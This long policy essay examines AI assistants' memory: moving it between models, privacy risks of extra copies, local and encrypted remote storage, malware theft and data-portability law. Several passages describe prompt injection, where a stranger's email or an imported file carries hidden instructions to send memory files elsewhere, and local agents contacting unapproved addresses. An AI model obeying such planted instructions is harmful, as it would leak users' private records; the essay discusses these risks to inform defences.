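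This helps explain why *MemShift* found so little damage. Its invented people's records stayed available when the model changed, but a user who pastes a list into Claude leaves the records behind. Fixed-form records did best in Goyal and Ray's test, but the researchers had designed the slots to fit the scripted histories. Real lives are harder to fit into slots, and a form with a space for "attitude to risk" might have recorded Ruth's bad night as readily as her job title.

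Other experiments also found that memory loses some value when it moves to a different model. In *Rosetta Memory* (2026), seven models read one another's memories, and reuse was much easier when the writer and reader were the same model or closely aligned. A trained translation step almost removed the difference. *MIGRO* (2026) reports that a memory system designed for such moves beat simpler methods after every change of model it tested. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that memory from another model was sometimes worse than a model's own but often still better than none. Someone who left ChatGPT without their memory would start with none, so even a lossy transfer makes leaving easier.

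Most of these results come from models far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and from scripted material. Stronger models probably write better notes, but they still benefit from full records. When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 every relevant record, it correctly worked out 92% of the definition-based items that had changed, compared with 50% when it saw only a selection.

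### More copies in more hands

The better transfer therefore exposes more. If Ruth uploaded her chat history to Gemini, Google would receive the hospital conversation, the secret job search and, after October, her complaints about her sister, who never agreed to any of this. Her old privacy choices wouldn't carry over. Even if she had opted out of training in ChatGPT, Google says it uses imported chats to train its models. Each extra copy also gives someone another chance to steal her data, and an imported file can contain instructions that somebody else planted.

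Riley proposes pairing the right to transfer with the right to delete, so that moving a record doesn't leave a second copy behind. This is sound in principle, but it depends on deletion working, and Jarin and colleagues found in their audit that deletion didn't fully work for ChatGPT. A user who deletes the old account's contents will usually be better off than one who doesn't, but can't be sure that only one copy remains.

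Ruth could also move only part of her chat history. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes Selective Memory, an open-source tool that CDT built for this purpose. The tool opens a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude and uses simple keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, then saves a clean file for the new service. The tool runs on the user's own device, so no other company sees the original file during the sorting.

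The tool would probably flag Ruth's February conversation, which is about a hospital letter. It might miss some of her job search, because a chat about how to word a CV may contain nothing that matches a keyword rule. What counts as sensitive also varies by place. Tech and Social Cohesion, a newsletter that covers peacebuilding, mentions ethnicity and protest activity, and warns that a readable archive on a phone could put its owner in danger at a checkpoint. Using the tool means installing the programming language Python and reviewing conversations one by one, which few people will do for three years of chats. CDT calls the tool a demonstration to prompt AI companies to act. Most people would benefit only if the companies built the same choices into their own export and import pages.

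A pasted list is much easier to filter. It is plain text, often short enough to read in a few minutes, and Anthropic tells users that they can change the prompt to leave out sensitive information. Ruth could delete the line about stability before Claude received it. She might not have read the list until she switched. The objection about copying is therefore strongest against moving whole transcripts, and a user who wants the accuracy of transcripts has to accept some of the risk or sort through them.

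A shared store avoids repeated copying, but its operator holds all the data, and each assistant that reads from it receives some. Moure and colleagues would limit what an application can do and for how long. They would ban companies from using intimate conversations to target advertising, and let users erase what an assistant has learned. The assistant would keep no long-term memory of conversations about health, money trouble or a personal crisis unless the user opted in. Under that last rule, it would not have stored Ruth's remark in February.

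Permissions on a shared store are only useful if users can withdraw them. In *MemShift*, Xu and colleagues included cases in which an invented person withdrew an assistant's permission to see something. Every stored memory of derived facts that they measured still leaked information afterwards.

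## The case for memory kept on the user's own device

Supporters of local memory don't want to depend on a company to delete their data. A company can't train a model on notes it never received, and a break-in at its servers can't expose them. The company also can't withdraw the notes or change the rules for deleting them, as Anthropic did with Claude's memory in 2026.

Local memory might also give an assistant more to work with, because people may share more when they know where it goes. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, start from a limit on any personal assistant:

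I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

Here S is the user's situation, H is everything the assistant has received about the user, and A is what the assistant does. I measures how much one of these reveals about another. The inequality means an assistant can fit its answers to a person only as well as its information about that person allows. A better model makes better use of H but can't add to it. Talebirad and colleagues think local processing would let people add a great deal to H, through "continuous capture without continuous external disclosure".

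If they are right, a modest model with details of Ruth's savings and job search might advise her better than a stronger one that she told very little. But the inequality sets only an upper limit. Ruth's assistant had plenty of information in June, and one piece of it made the answer worse. The practical evidence is also thin, since the prototype Talebirad and colleagues describe had one user for six months.

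People use "local" for designs that protect users' privacy to very different degrees. Some engineers promise similar privacy from a remote store that its operator can't read.

| Design | Where the notes are | Where the model runs | What the model's provider receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local store, local model | User's device | User's device | Nothing, unless a tool on the device sends it |
| Local store, remote model | User's device | Provider's servers | Each request, with the notes retrieved for it |
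| Remote store its operator can't read | A company's servers, encrypted | A protected part of the servers, or an outside provider | Nothing readable, or text with names and numbers masked |

### Running the model at home

The full argument applies only if the model also runs on the user's device. How much a user gives up by running the model locally depends on what a home computer can handle. By late 2026 hobbyists were running Qwen 3.8 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the RTX 3090, a graphics card from 2020. Compressed to four bits each, a common choice, the model's 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 of the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for the context.

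Much smaller models can already do the routine work of memory. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting memory on rented servers, used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to summarise a user's day, extract preferences and update a profile. It could call on a commercial model for harder reasoning, such as following a chain of links between records. The small models in Goyal and Ray's test also answered well from tidy records, though much less well from their own notes. Talebirad and colleagues cite an analysis of 51 open models in which the best capability for a given number of parameters rose sharply over time, so a single machine can run increasingly capable models.

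Someone with a good graphics card can run a useful private assistant at home. It could probably explain a hospital letter or help with a message to a sister. The largest downloadable models need far more memory than a home computer has, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on their makers' servers, so a user with long or difficult work would notice that the local assistant is less capable. Another drawback of a fully local assistant is that no provider is watching for misuse.

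In *Mobile Experiences* (2026), the phone maker OPPO and its research partner OpenKG write that memory systems built for data centres don't transfer well to phones because phones have limited storage, battery power, speed and computing capacity. They say it is still an open research question whether an assistant can build and update its memory entirely on the device.

Even a local model can send data out if it has tools for fetching web pages or running commands. InsiderLLM's guide *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (November 2026) describes Qwen 3.8 agents that tried to contact made-up Alibaba Cloud addresses, both in a laboratory and on people's own machines. Nobody outside Alibaba knows why. The guide recommends putting the tools on a network with no outside connection or letting them reach only approved addresses. Few people would think to test the block afterward or know how. They should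 test it, because one Linux setting meant to cut off the network let everything through without a warning.

### Notes that leave with each request

Most people who want local memory also want a strong model, so they keep the notes on their own device and rent the model. OpenClaw, a well-known example, is free software that gives an AI model ongoing jobs across a person's accounts, such as watching a mailbox and sending a message when something important arrives. According to *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026), OpenClaw's setup program looks for access the user already has, such as a Claude or ChatGPT login or a suitable local model. The same notes can therefore be used with a hosted model or a local one.

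OpenClaw writes its memory as plain text files in a folder on the user's machine. One file contains the user's preferences, another lasting facts and decisions, and a dated file records each day. Ruth could open any of them in a text editor. The preferences file stores each entry as an instruction, with the date of the observation and a label showing whether it still applies. Her remark in February might have been stored as "Recommend stable options", with a date that would have helped her question it. But an instruction could have influenced the model more strongly than a description of her did.

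Deleting the entry might not be enough here either. The daily note from February would remain, and the background process that moves useful material from daily notes into long-term memory could bring the point back. Unlike with ChatGPT, Ruth could search the whole folder for "stability" and "uncertainty" and remove every note that mentioned them.

Each time Ruth asks a remote model for help, her laptop sends the provider her request and the notes it has retrieved.

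Suppose Ruth has 1,000 notes, and the software picks 8 different ones at random for each request. The chance that a request leaves out any particular note is 992 in 1,000. After n requests, the chance that the note has never left the laptop is 0.992 multiplied by itself n times. The expected number of notes that the provider has seen is therefore:

1,000 × (1 − 0.992ⁿ)

This comes to about 552 notes after 100 requests and about 910 after 300. At ten requests a day, Ruth would reach 300 requests in a month.

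Real retrieval isn't random, so the true figures would be lower. Someone who mostly asks about payroll will send the same payroll notes over and over. OpenClaw also has an optional setting that favours recent material by halving the weight of a daily note every 30 days. The provider accumulates the notes only if it keeps the requests. If it deleted each request after answering, it would have about eight notes at a time. But the user would have to trust the provider to delete them, and local memory was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

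A low count could also be misleading, because the notes sent most often are likely to be the most revealing. OpenClaw loads the preferences file and the long-term memory file at the start of every session, whatever the user asks. Ruth's line about stability would leave the laptop with the first request of the day, even if she only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

The search itself can expose everything much sooner. To find notes by meaning rather than only by matching words, the software converts them into embeddings. According to OpenClaw's *Memory search*, the program uses OpenAI's service for this by default. If Ruth had set up access to OpenAI, the text of all 1,000 notes could go there for indexing before she asked any questions. She could prevent this by installing a local embedding model of about 0.6 gigabytes or by searching with keywords alone. If the local model fails, OpenClaw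 switches to keyword search instead of sending the notes to a company. These are good options, but a user has to know about the default.

OpenClaw's incognito mode doesn't save the usual transcript or automatic memory to the user's disk, but the model's provider still receives every message, as Pogorelec points out.

Much of the case for a local store remains when the model is remote, but it has more to do with control than secrecy. Ruth can read the complete record, correct it without asking anyone and use it with a different model. OpenClaw can also import the memory files that two rival coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, leave on the same computer. It copies the files without changing the originals, so neither company has to provide an export. Users can't do this with the memories that ChatGPT and Claude store on company servers.

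### Who stores the files in Anthropic's tool

Anthropic's memory tool for developers lets the developer of each application decide where to store the memory files, and Anthropic doesn't store them itself. Ready-made versions for two programming languages save the files in a folder on whatever computer runs the program. If that computer is Ruth's laptop, her memory is local. If it is a payroll software company's server, that company is her provider and holds the memory, and she may have no way to see it.

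Wherever the files are stored, the company that runs the model receives the text of any file Claude opens. It normally receives the file names too, because Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling Claude to look at its memory folder before doing anything else. A name like "hospital_scan.txt" reveals something about the user even if Claude never opens the file.

The developer is responsible for keeping the files safe. Anthropic notes that Claude usually refuses to write down sensitive information, but suggests that developers add their own filter if they need a stronger guarantee. It also recommends deleting files that haven't been used for a long time and checking that requests can't reach files outside the memory folder. So Ruth has to trust one more company to do all this, probably a smaller one than Anthropic.

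### A remote store that its operator can't read

MemTrust is designed to give users the privacy of a local store without tying the memory to one device. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the memory in this protected area, so an administrator with full control of the server should see only scrambled data.

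Ruth can't see what is running in a distant data centre, so she needs evidence that the protected area is real and contains the right program. Attestation provides it:

1. When her app connects, the server's processor produces a report with a digital fingerprint of the software in the protected area. It signs the report with a key tied to the chip.
2. The app checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they don't match, it sends nothing.
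3. If they match, the app opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the rest of the server can't read the traffic.
4. The software decrypts Ruth's notes there, searches them, and encrypts anything it writes to the company's ordinary disks.

MemTrust gives each memory its own key and deletes the memory by destroying the key. The encrypted text may stay on a disk for years, but nobody can read it. This is much simpler than finding every copy, and it would work well for the line about stability, provided that nothing had already sent that line to an outside service.

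Zhou and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 20% on business workloads, plus a delay of 150 to 250 milliseconds when a user first connects. Hiding which records a search accesses adds more overhead, doubling the work if the system fetches one decoy for every real result.

Zhou and colleagues say the user still has to trust AMD's hardware, the Linux system inside the protected area and MemTrust's own code, which is about 20,000 lines long. They also acknowledge that the Python software inside gives attackers a large target. An observer could still learn something from the timing and size of the traffic. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is any good, so somebody competent has to read the code and publish the fingerprint of the version they checked.

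The hardware can't be fully trusted either. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract cryptographic keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company that runs the data centre has.

The choice of model may matter even more. MemTrust can run an open model inside protected hardware, so the notes never leave that hardware. If the user chooses an outside commercial model, the system masks names, phone numbers and similar details before sending the text, replacing "John Smith" with "[PERSON_1]", for example, and restores them in the answer. Ruth's remark about not being able to cope with uncertainty contains no such details, so it would be sent unchanged. Zhou and colleagues accept that someone could work out sensitive facts from the masked text, and they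 recommend this option mainly for material that isn't sensitive or for users who have agreed to it.

MemTrust describes its result as equivalent to local storage, which is an overstatement. Two of the four researchers also work for Supermem AI, an AI-memory company. With MemTrust, Ruth would have to trust a chip maker that has little interest in her notes, instead of a company that would like to use them. That is an improvement for someone who won't run a server at home.

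### Assistants built into phones

Phone makers can offer local memory to people who would never install OpenClaw, because their messages, photos and calendars are already on their phones. iOS 27 gave Siri, Apple's assistant, access to messages, emails and other personal information (Ahmed, 2026, *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*). The new Siri uses Google's Gemini models but is a separate product from Google's own assistant (Lovejoy, 2026, *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini*).

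The new Siri's models run partly on the phone and partly on servers that use a system called Private Cloud Compute, according to MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). When Apple introduced that system in 2024, it promised that the servers would use a person's data only to answer the request and wouldn't keep it. It also promised that a phone would send data only to servers whose software Apple had published for inspection. This resembles attestation in MemTrust, but MemTrust's servers also store the memory, while Apple's only process the request. If Apple's design works as promised, the servers keep nothing after each answer, so the count of notes seen never builds up.

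*Mobile Experiences* describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which the phone's assistant would keep a shared memory of the user, while each app would keep its own detailed records and pass on only what seemed useful. A notes app might forward a saved note but not every tap and scroll. Users would choose which apps could contribute. In one example, a finance app reports purchases and the assistant infers that the user tends to buy barbecue late at night.

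That example shows a limit of the local approach. A guess about someone's eating habits is still inferred data when it is stored on their phone, and a phone that monitors every app can make more such guesses than a chatbot. Keeping them on the phone stops other companies from collecting them, but it doesn't make them accurate or mean that the user chose to have them. The phone maker still writes the assistant and decides what each update changes. OPPO also has a commercial interest, since *Mobile Experiences* predicts that good on-device memory will determine which companies dominate the next generation of services.

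### Lost devices and several devices

A user who loses or breaks their laptop also loses any memory stored only on it. Backups address this, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full ones. If a backup is encrypted, any company can store it without being able to read it. Someone still has to set up the backup and keep the key, and whether people look after their own records this well is a separate question. Encrypting the laptop's disk protects the memory from an ordinary thief, but seizure by police or border officials raises other problems.

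Software updates can also cause losses. OpenClaw 2.0 moved users' past conversations into a database in August 2026. Pogorelec advises making a backup before upgrading, because anyone who goes back to an older version won't see conversations from after the move. This weakens the claim that nobody can change the rules for users who store memory locally. Still, Ruth could refuse the upgrade and keep her files, at least until she needed a security fix.

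Using several devices is harder. Ruth might delete the line about stability on her laptop while her phone kept an old copy, and the next sync could restore it. An ordinary file-syncing service would keep the copies in sync, but it would put readable notes on its servers. A service that encrypts files before they leave the device avoids this. It is simpler than MemTrust because the server has to store the notes but not search them.

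Ruth could also keep one copy at home and send it questions from her phone through a messaging app such as Telegram, which works with OpenClaw. But Telegram's servers would then handle the questions and answers, including anything the answers repeat from her notes. MemTrust deals with this problem best, since any of her devices could reach the same protected store.

### Malware and agents with access to everything

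An assistant's memory kept in plain text files is as easy for a thief to read as for its owner. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hudson Rock, a security firm, had found malware that copied a victim's OpenClaw folder. The malware searched the computer for promising file types and folder names, rather than for OpenClaw specifically, and took the assistant's memory files, an access token and a private key. The token could have let an attacker connect to the victim's assistant remotely if the computer accepted outside connections. Hudson Rock expects criminals to write tools designed to steal these files.

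The folder may contain more than the user realises. The Cloud Security Alliance warns in its analysis of the software that session logs include entire conversations and stay on the disk until someone sets a limit. Version 2.0 also leaves part of a transcript unencrypted in the user's browser profile to speed up loading. OpenClaw's security model offers little help once an intruder is inside, because users are expected to treat anyone who can change the files in its folder as a trusted operator, and malware running under Ruth's login could change them.

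The same kind of malware usually steals passwords and logins from the browser, which could open Ruth's ChatGPT account too. Local storage also forces a thief to infect people one at a time, while a single fault at a provider can affect millions. But a provider can cancel a stolen login, ask for a second proof of identity or notice an unusual download, whereas nobody can revoke access to a text file once a thief has copied it. Encrypting the notes with a key that only the assistant's program can use would defeat a simple sweep like the one Hudson Rock found, but not malware that waits until the program unlocks them. It would also make the files less convenient to read and edit, and that convenience is much of their appeal.

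Another danger is the access people give these assistants. The Data Transfer Initiative describes people giving OpenClaw all their local files and the logins to their online accounts, and calls this "a wildly insecure path". It cites Simon Willison's warning that OpenClaw is the technology most likely to cause a "Challenger disaster", after the space shuttle that exploded in 1986. An email from a stranger could contain hidden instructions to send the memory files somewhere, an attack security engineers call prompt injection. An agent that can read the email, open the files and send messages might obey.

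OpenClaw's background process keeps material from untrusted sources out of long-term memory, so a claim in a stranger's email shouldn't be stored there as a fact about Ruth. Users can also require approval for certain actions or confine the agent to part of the machine. But the model may not follow a note in memory such as "ask Ruth before emailing anyone". OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and tells users to rely on the approval settings instead.

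The best reply is that this danger comes from the agent's access, not from where the memory is stored. An agent with the same logins and a memory on OpenAI's servers could do just as much damage. People who want local memory can have it without handing over their accounts. Context-use, a free tool from Fabric, runs on the user's computer and turns downloaded archives, such as a ChatGPT history, into background information for an agent, which never gets a login. The Data Transfer Initiative, which counts Fabric among its affiliates, regards this as a safe way to use a full personal history. It is safer than sharing logins, since an agent without Ruth's email password can't send messages as her. But her archive would still include the hospital conversation, and if the agent used a remote model, the model's provider would receive any parts of the archive the agent retrieved.

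## What data-portability rights have achieved in practice

Ruth can download her chat history and hand it to an agent partly because of European law. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has included a right to data portability, which lets people obtain their data in a reusable form or have one company send it to another. The Data Transfer Initiative credits the GDPR with making people everywhere expect at least a download. The record since 2018 suggests that this right isn't enough to give users control over an assistant's memory without new standards or laws, and some older portability rules that worked much better help explain why.

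### Which parts of a memory the law covers

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people receive the personal data they have "provided to" a company, in "a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", and pass it to another company. The company normally has a month to respond, or three if the request is complicated, and usually can't charge.

The right applies only if the company processes the data by automated means, which any assistant does, and its legal basis is the person's consent or a contract with them. Zweifel-Keegan (2024) points out in *Portable Trust* that this excludes "legitimate interests", a widely used legal basis that requires neither. Google cites consent for Gemini's memory in the EU and the UK, so it meets the legal-basis condition there. A provider that could justify its memory feature under legitimate interests would owe users no portable copy of that data.

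The right to data portability covers only data that a person has "provided". In their *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), Europe's privacy regulators, meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, interpreted that word broadly. They included what people knowingly hand over and what a service observes while they use it, such as their search history or location, but excluded inferred data. *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (Wong and Henderson, 2019) explains that the guidelines aren't binding, but regulators can refer to them when they enforce the law. The UK kept the right when it left the EU, and the British regulator's guidance, the ICO's *Right to data portability*, also limits it to information the person provided.

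Article 15, the right of access, has no such limit and covers all the personal data a company holds about someone, including inferences the company has made. People can also ask why the company uses the data and who receives it. The right is meant to let people check a record rather than reuse it, so the copy doesn't have to be in a format another service can load. The table applies both rights to Ruth's memory, though a company could dispute some of the entries.

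| Ruth's record | Portability (Article 20) | Access (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages in the February transcript | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant's replies | Doubtful, since she didn't provide them | Yes, where they contain data about her |
| "Ruth is allergic to penicillin" | Probably, if she told the assistant so | Yes |
| The line about stability in her memory profile | No, on the regulators' reading | Yes |
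| Her complaints about her sister | Yes, unless this harms the sister's rights | Yes, with a similar limit |

The right to move data therefore excludes the one line that changed Ruth's answers. That would help her, because the line was mistaken, but the right also excludes correct inferences, such as how much detail she likes in an explanation, and losing those is a large part of lock-in. The legal scholar Paul De Hert and colleagues argue that the exclusion is justified because inferences are the company's own intellectual work. That argument is reasonable for a credit-scoring formula but weaker for a sentence that reworded something Ruth typed, which she could have without learning anything about how the model works. *The right to data portability in the fair data economy*, published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, suggests widening Article 20 to cover inferred data.

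American state laws differ on what data companies must provide in portable form. California's privacy law requires a portable copy of information "obtained from the consumer", which must be machine-readable only to the extent technically feasible. Colorado's covers personal data regardless of its source, but it lets companies withhold trade secrets and limits people to two requests a year. Ruth would probably have a better claim in Colorado than in Europe to a portable copy of the line about stability.

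Article 20 also gives people the right to have one company send their data directly to another, but only "where technically feasible". According to the recitals, which explain how to read the law, companies don't have to maintain compatible systems. Two companies can therefore make a direct transfer infeasible by never building the connection. The article also doesn't oblige the new company to accept the data.

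### What companies did when people asked

Wong and Henderson tested the right to data portability soon after it took effect by sending 230 requests to a wide range of companies. They counted 172 (74.8%) as successful, including those where the company replied that it held no data about the requester. Some files were in formats that didn't meet the legal standard, and some companies confused portability with other rights.

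A user who wants to switch services also needs a new service that can import the exported file. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) tested both exporting and importing data. In 2020, three of the researchers requested their data from 182 services, including many of the most visited websites in Germany and others where they already had accounts. Where they had no account, they opened one and used it for a few days before sending the request. Of the 182 services, 135 sent an export on time, but only 52 of those sent all the data the researchers had actively provided in a suitable format.

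The results for imports were worse. Of 190 services, 146 offered no way to bring data in, and none directly accepted a file that another service had produced under Article 20. PortMyData, a project on connected devices such as fitness trackers, found that 39% of the privacy policies it reviewed mentioned portability but none mentioned importing.

Companies' compliance with data-portability rules barely improved with time. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024) tracks 129 services, of which 31% fully complied in 2020, 29% in 2021 and 33% in 2022. Only 16% fully complied in all three years, and 53% never did. Of 137 services checked for data import, 96 had no import option in 2020, and only three of those had added one by 2022.

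"Fully complied" is a strict standard. The researchers counted a PDF as a failure, though it would be good enough for someone who only wanted to read their data. Larger services also did better than smaller ones, and the best-known assistants come from very large companies and already have export pages, so Ruth would probably get a file without much trouble. The file might not contain her assistant's memory of her, though, because ChatGPT's official export leaves out saved memories.

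Popular services gave people more kinds of data than less popular ones did, which surprised the researchers. Economic theory had led them to expect that market leaders would hand over as little as possible, to avoid helping rivals. Syrmoudis and colleagues explain the result by the lack of any working system for direct transfers. A company loses little by including more data in a file that no competitor can load. Smaller rivals could have built import tools to attract the leaders' users, but in the later study most still seemed to treat the law as just a compliance requirement. Among providers of AI assistants, Anthropic and Google have broken this pattern by building import tools to compete for users, though no law required them to.

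Consumers didn't push companies very hard. Kuebler-Wachendorff, Luzsa and colleagues (2021), in *The Right to Data Portability*, found that consumers barely knew the right existed. In a 2019 survey, between 6% and 19% of respondents in each EU country said they had used it, which seems to contradict that finding, though some may have been thinking of an ordinary download. Regulators also showed little interest. As of November 2020, a public list of GDPR penalties contained no fine for breaking Article 20. In 2024, Zweifel-Keegan still described portability as the least exercised GDPR right, with few, if any, court cases.

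The right may even discourage switching. The economists Wing Man Wynne Lam and Xingyi Liu argue that people who expect to be able to take their data elsewhere may give a market leader more of it. The leader can then use the extra data to improve its service, which makes leaving less attractive. The argument is theoretical, but it fits assistants well. If Ruth believed that she could move her memory at any time, she might tell her first assistant more, and she would not learn how much of it could be moved until she tried.

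### What people learn from asking for a copy

Rights of access have a patchy record too. In September 2026, Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* reported that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers had failed to fulfil people's requests under US state privacy laws. Data brokers collect and sell information about people who are mostly not their customers. Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) sent access requests to all 543 brokers on California's official register, and more than 40% never replied. KVPR's radio interview *Why it's so hard to access your data from companies* (2026) covers the reporter Reece Rogers's unsuccessful attempt to get his data from 100 ordinary companies.

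Data brokers are a poor guide to how an assistant's provider would behave. They have no accounts for most of the people in their files, so they have to work out who is making a request, and their business suffers when people find out what they do. A provider already knows which memory belongs to which login. The broker results are more useful for showing what an honest answer to a request can reveal.

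*Who's buying your personal data* (Lecher, 2026) describes the 58-page answer that Tracey Reed, who works for a non-profit in Oregon, received from the data broker Acxiom. The answer covered her supposed income, education, shopping and charitable giving, and listed dozens of companies that had bought data or inferences about her. Reed said that much of the information was wrong. She could learn this only because the answer included Acxiom's inferences about her as well as information she had disclosed.

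With a similar answer in March, Ruth could have seen the line about stability eight months earlier and demanded a correction under the GDPR. Access would have helped her more than portability, though debates about AI memory give portability far more attention. The two rights also overlap in practice. *GDPR: When the Right to Access Personal Data Becomes a Threat* (2020) found that 52.7% of the companies that answered access requests sent structured files, apparently because they used one procedure for both rights. A user who asks for access may therefore get a file that another assistant can load, with the inferences included.

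### Phone numbers, bank accounts and social networks

Portability has changed markets before. Regulators in many countries required telephone networks to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. In Britain, a mobile customer texts the old network for a code and gives it to the new one, which normally takes over the number by the next working day. After the United States introduced mobile number portability in 2003, the economist Minjung Park found that prices fell within seven months, by about 1% on the plans with the fewest minutes and by nearly 7% on those with the most. Customers who never switched could benefit too, because their network now ran a greater risk of losing them.

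Banks can be used to compare two kinds of rules, because they are subject to both Article 20 and their own switching rules. In the 2021 study, more than 90% of the financial and legal services failed to comply fully with Article 20, mostly because they sent files in the wrong format. Yet the same industry had the highest share of services offering full imports. Syrmoudis and colleagues think this high share was very likely a result of the EU's Payment Accounts Directive, which requires banks to help customers switch accounts. This suggests that banks could move data well when a law specified which data to move and required the receiving bank to help.

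Open banking, the consent-based access to account data that Moure and colleagues point to, gives an outside firm new transactions as they happen, so the data doesn't go out of date like a downloaded file. In Britain, the competition regulator made the nine largest banks adopt one technical standard, and the service began in January 2018. By 2024 it had more than ten million users. Most stayed with their bank and used the connection to see several accounts in one budgeting app, show a lender their income or make a payment.

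Social networks have offered downloads for years without anything comparable happening. People usually use a social network because their friends are on it, and a person who leaves Facebook with a file of old posts can't take those friends to the next network.

| | Phone numbers | Open banking in the UK | Social networks | Assistants' memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common format | The number itself | One technical standard | None in general use | None in general use |
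| What companies must do | Release the number and complete the switch | Answer requests from authorised firms | Let users export data | Let users export data |
| Continuous access | Not needed | Yes, while the customer consents | Only from the largest networks, in the EU | No |
| What the user gains | People can still reach them | Budgeting, loans and payments | Little, as friends stay behind | Better answers from a new assistant |

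Three older cases can't show which of these differences mattered most. It was probably the duties on companies, given how differently banks performed under the two rules. How much users gain must matter too, since no duty would make a file of old Facebook posts very useful.

On that last point, assistants are more like banks than social networks, because Ruth's memory would be useful to a new assistant even if nobody she knew had switched. But phone numbers and bank transfers mean the same thing to every provider, while an assistant's notes don't carry over as well, as Goyal and Ray's experiment showed. A law could therefore guarantee that Ruth's memory is transferred, but not that the new assistant uses it well.

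Convenience also affects whether people use a right, as California's experience with deletion shows. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reports that close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers had received no deletion requests, according to their latest disclosures. People had to contact each broker separately. The state has since opened a single page that sends a request to all of them, and more than 475,000 Californians had used it by August, according to the Office of Governor Newsom (2026). Deletion is simpler than moving data because nobody has to receive the data. Still, it seems unlikely that people who wouldn't write to a broker would write to an AI company and cite Article 20.

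### The law on assistants in 2026

The EU has a stronger portability rule than Article 20, but it applies to few companies. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022, the European Commission can designate very large companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services, such as a search engine or an app store. A gatekeeper must give users of that service free and effective tools for moving their data, including continuous, real-time access. It must give the same access to outside companies that a user authorises, much as banks must under open banking.

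The DMA lists virtual assistants among the services that the Commission can designate. During a review of the act, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, and others urged the Commission to designate virtual assistants and chatbots. In March 2026, the Data Transfer Initiative still described this as a request. Google is a gatekeeper for its search engine, but that doesn't automatically bring Gemini under the same duty. Without a designation for the assistant itself, Ruth has only her GDPR rights.

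The main benefit of designation for her would be continuous access, which would let a second assistant keep up with changes to her memory. She still might not get the whole profile, because the duty covers data that users provide or generate through their activity. A provider could argue, as under Article 20, that its own software generated the line about stability.

Utah's Digital Choice Act, with an effective date of July 2026, requires social media services to let people move their data, including their connections to other users. It addresses the problem of leaving friends behind when switching services more directly than Article 20 does, and several other states have considered similar laws. The act doesn't cover AI assistants, so it gives users no rights over an assistant's memory, but it could be a model for a law that does.

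A federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, would take American law in the other direction. Consumer Reports objects that it would exempt companies from access, correction and deletion requests if they don't share data with third parties. The exemption makes some sense if the main danger is the sale of personal data, but it would be perverse for an assistant's memory. A provider that kept Ruth's profile to itself might not have to give her a copy, even though keeping it to itself is what creates lock-in.

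Nobody wrote any of these laws with an assistant's memory in mind. *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data* (Riley, 2025) argues that companies could make further regulation unnecessary by building good portability tools themselves. The import tools of 2026 give this some support, but the earlier record doesn't, since import options hardly changed in three years even though Article 20 was in force throughout. Competition between AI companies may keep the tools improving for now, but a company well ahead of its rivals would have less reason to maintain a good export tool.

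*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and two colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical change. It argues that European law still serves the companies that hold data better than the people the data describes, because those people can only ask for a copy. Instead, individuals would gather their data in a secure personal space under their own control, where AI applications could use it. One of the four co-founded Prifina, a personal-data company, so he has a stake in the idea. The proposed space resembles the shared memory store and would suit Ruth better than repeated requests. But someone would still have to make assistants save their memories there, and the experience of banks suggests that a general right wouldn't be enough.

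### False requests and unsafe recipients

Making an AI assistant's memory easier to move also makes it easier to steal. In 2019 the Oxford researcher James Pavur sent access requests to 150 companies in his fiancée's name, with her permission. About a quarter of the companies that held data about her handed it over without properly checking who was asking.

The portability studies found similar carelessness about checking identity. Of the 135 services that sent Syrmoudis and colleagues an export in 2020, 31 asked for no authentication, and most of those just replied to the researchers' email with the data. In the follow-up, between 21 and 30 services a year did the same. Someone who had broken into Ruth's email could have obtained her data from such a company without knowing any other password. Large services generally asked for more proof, so a well-known assistant is probably safer than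 these figures suggest. But sending its export to the wrong person could do more harm, since one file could contain everything Ruth told the assistant in a year.

A company can also ask for too much personal information before it fulfills a request. The brokers that answered van Kempen and colleagues often wanted details they hadn't previously held, so people had to give up more privacy to use a privacy right. In August 2026, California's privacy regulator announced that the broker LocateSmarter must pay $116,490, partly because it had required people to provide part of their Social Security number to opt out (CalPrivacy, 2026). Assistant providers can avoid most of this problem by asking users to log in again and confirm the export on a second device, though that wouldn't stop someone who controlled both the account and the device, such as an abusive partner.

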